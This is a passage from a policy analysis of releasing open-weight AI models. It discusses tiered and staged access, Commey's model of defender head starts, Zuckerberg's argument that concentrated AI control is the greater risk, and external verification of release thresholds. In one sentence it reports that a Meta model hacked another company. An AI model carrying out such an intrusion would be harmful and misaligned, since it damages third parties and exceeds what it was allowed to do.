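| No release | Those that no form of access makes safe | Nobody outside the developer |

Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Developers would assess their models against these standards before release. Özcan and colleagues recommend safety cases, structured arguments that link a specific safety claim to evidence. They don't propose numerical thresholds or say who decides if a developer and an institute disagree.

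The second tier follows the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give vetted researchers access under security rules. This approach is riskier for model weights than it looks, because one leak can turn a restricted release into an open one. If 1,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Verified downloads therefore make sense for small groups, or for models that would cause limited harm if they leaked, while a sandbox is safer in other cases.

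### Staged release

Thinking Machines also varies access, but it mostly widens access to the same model over time. Thinking Machines Lab describes these possible stages:

| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders | Send requests to the hosted model | Find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the hosted model | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
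| Vetted safety researchers | Examine the model's internals | Study how it fails and how dangerous it could become |
| The public | Use the hosted model under monitoring | Reveal patterns of misuse |
| Anyone | Download the weights | Gain the full benefits of openness |

The company decides when to move to the next stage and doesn't commit to ending with open weights. At each stage, it aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, or what should make it stop. The procedure is sensible, but it isn't yet a threshold because it lacks those criteria.

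Thinking Machines has already used part of this procedure. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it announced on November 5 that the model would first be available as a hosted service. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. Announcing a date before the tests are finished puts some pressure on a company to keep to it. Artificial Analysis said in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that publishing the weights would make the model the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. Tse and colleagues describe a similar sequence for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made available to vetted security partners and then to the public before releasing the weights.

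A head start of a week or two may be too short to help many defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that it works only if defenders put protection in place before the public release, and before attackers get a similar model some other way. If all these times are random and independent, with constant rates, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where τ is the length of the head start in years, μ is the rate at which defenders finish, and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. The table uses Commey's baseline of 0.95 a year for λ, which means that sophisticated attackers take a little over a year on average. The two defenders are invented.

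| Head start | Defender who needs two weeks on average | Defender who needs three months on average |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 39% | 7% |
| Two weeks | 62% | 14% |
| Three months | 96% | 57% |
| Six months | 96% | 74% |

A browser maker that updates its users' software automatically might be like the first defender. A hospital with old equipment is more like the second, and would get little from a two-week delay. The length of each stage should therefore depend on how quickly the people at risk can act.

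### The case for openness

Withholding weights also has major drawbacks, including for safety research. Thinking Machines Lab notes that people know how shallow refusal training is only because researchers could study open weights directly. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims without asking permission.

Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, because a security team can adapt one to its own systems. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for AI security tools, fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws. Thinking Machines Lab now offers grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research, including research on whether training can improve defensive skills more than offensive ones. If it can, openness and security would conflict less.

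Besides protecting confidential data, open weights let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. New companies can build on a published model instead of paying to train one, which makes it harder for a few firms to control the market. Estimates of the value of these benefits are rough. Özcan and colleagues cite a study estimating that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run, but they found little research specifically on open-weight models.

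The most ambitious argument is that people would keep one another's power in check if everyone had the most capable AI systems. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes it in the essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026). He argues that no single system can serve everyone because people's values conflict, and that if a few companies or governments controlled the most capable systems, they could use them against everyone else. For example, he says a superintelligent lawyer would be unfair if only one person had it but would make courts fairer if everyone did. He told Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

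This argument is serious because concentrated control over very capable AI could itself be a catastrophe, and one that is hard to reverse. Even a cheap hosted service available to everyone doesn't fully solve the problem, because the host can still change it, watch its users or shut them out, all of which open weights prevent.

The argument is weaker where attacking is easier than defending. Zuckerberg expects widespread access to hacking skills to make systems more secure over time, because more people will find and fix flaws. But an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all, and Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favor attackers in the short term. The lawyer example works because both sides of a case get a lawyer, but in a biological attack, the victims' own AI systems would not make them immune. Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous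 materials and developing cures faster, which would help but will take time. The risk is not remote for Meta. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that one of the company's models had hacked another company days before the essay appeared.

Zuckerberg also says that defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they guard against. Publishing weights gives both sides the same model at the same time. Defenders may have more computing power, but getting the model first would add to their advantage, so this part of his argument supports staged release.

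### Counting benefits and the cost of delay

A threshold should count benefits in the same way as risks. If a developer says that a new model adds little risk because similar ones are already available, the model probably adds little benefit for the same reason. The threshold should count only what people gain from the weights beyond what existing open-weight models and a hosted version of the new model offer. That gain could be large for a hospital that can't send data elsewhere, and close to zero for someone who only wants a chatbot.

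Withholding a model also delays some groups more than others. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it helps the defenders more than it helps the sophisticated attackers. But opportunistic attackers, who rarely find substitutes, gain nearly the full capability.

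Commey warns that this calculation doesn't settle whether to publish. It compares hosted access, a head start for defenders, and open weights with and without safeguards. Each option is best under some assumptions, and how often depends heavily on the range of values considered. The calculation is more useful for showing what a release review should estimate, including who could get a substitute and how soon.

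Zuckerberg writes that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead in AI at risk. That may be true of a delay to all access, but a company that holds back only the weights can still sell the hosted model and learn from its users. Delaying the weights by a month means losing roughly one month of their extra benefits. He also accepts that when American companies have a longer lead, taking more time may lead to safer solutions.

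For everyday harms, developers can reasonably weigh these benefits against the damage case by case. For catastrophic harms, the benefits should influence where the limit is set, but a developer shouldn't be able to cite them later to justify releasing a model that exceeds the limit. By then the developer has already paid for training and has a strong incentive to find the benefits convincing.

### Who should check the evidence

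Developers don't bear most of the harm their models cause. If a release earns a company $10 million and causes $100 million in damage, of which the company pays 5%, the company still gains $5 million. Even an honest company with this incentive needs somebody else to check its evidence.

Meta's plan to give its independent directors authority over safety criteria is better than leaving the decision to one executive, and Zuckerberg encourages other companies to do something similar. But directors have a duty to the company, and Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. He also wants companies to share unfinished models with the government, without delaying releases, so that it can protect critical systems.

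A government institute or an independent testing organization is better placed to verify a threshold, if it has the weights before release, enough time to attack them and the right to publish its conclusions. For weapons, Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes work with security agencies on classified tests and publish guidance without the sensitive details. The testers also need the power to delay release, because their review is only advisory if the developer can publish the model before the tests end.

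Approval to release a model should not be permanent. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes the training data, training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. A model that passed as a hosted service would therefore need new tests before its developer released the weights.

### When developers elsewhere ignore the threshold

One company's caution can achieve little if another soon publishes an equally dangerous model. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model released the same month, scored higher than Opus 4 on an index of general ability, according to Özcan and colleagues. The index doesn't measure the ability to help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous.

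How much a release threshold achieves depends on how many other developers could release a similar model. Suppose five developers could each build the same dangerous model, and each would publish it after two years on average, independently of the rest. In Commey's model, their release rates add up, so the first release comes after 4.8 months on average. If one developer adopts a threshold and holds back, the average wait rises to six months, about five weeks longer. If four do, it rises to two years.

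A threshold therefore achieves most when the developer that follows it is well ahead of its competitors, and very little when that developer is only average among them. Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China, so a threshold that only American and European companies follow would leave out the developers whose decisions matter most. However, Z.ai helped write a framework that calls for suspending dangerous releases, which governments could build on. Until more developers accept such limits, the main benefit of withholding a model is time, which helps defenders only if they get early access to the model.
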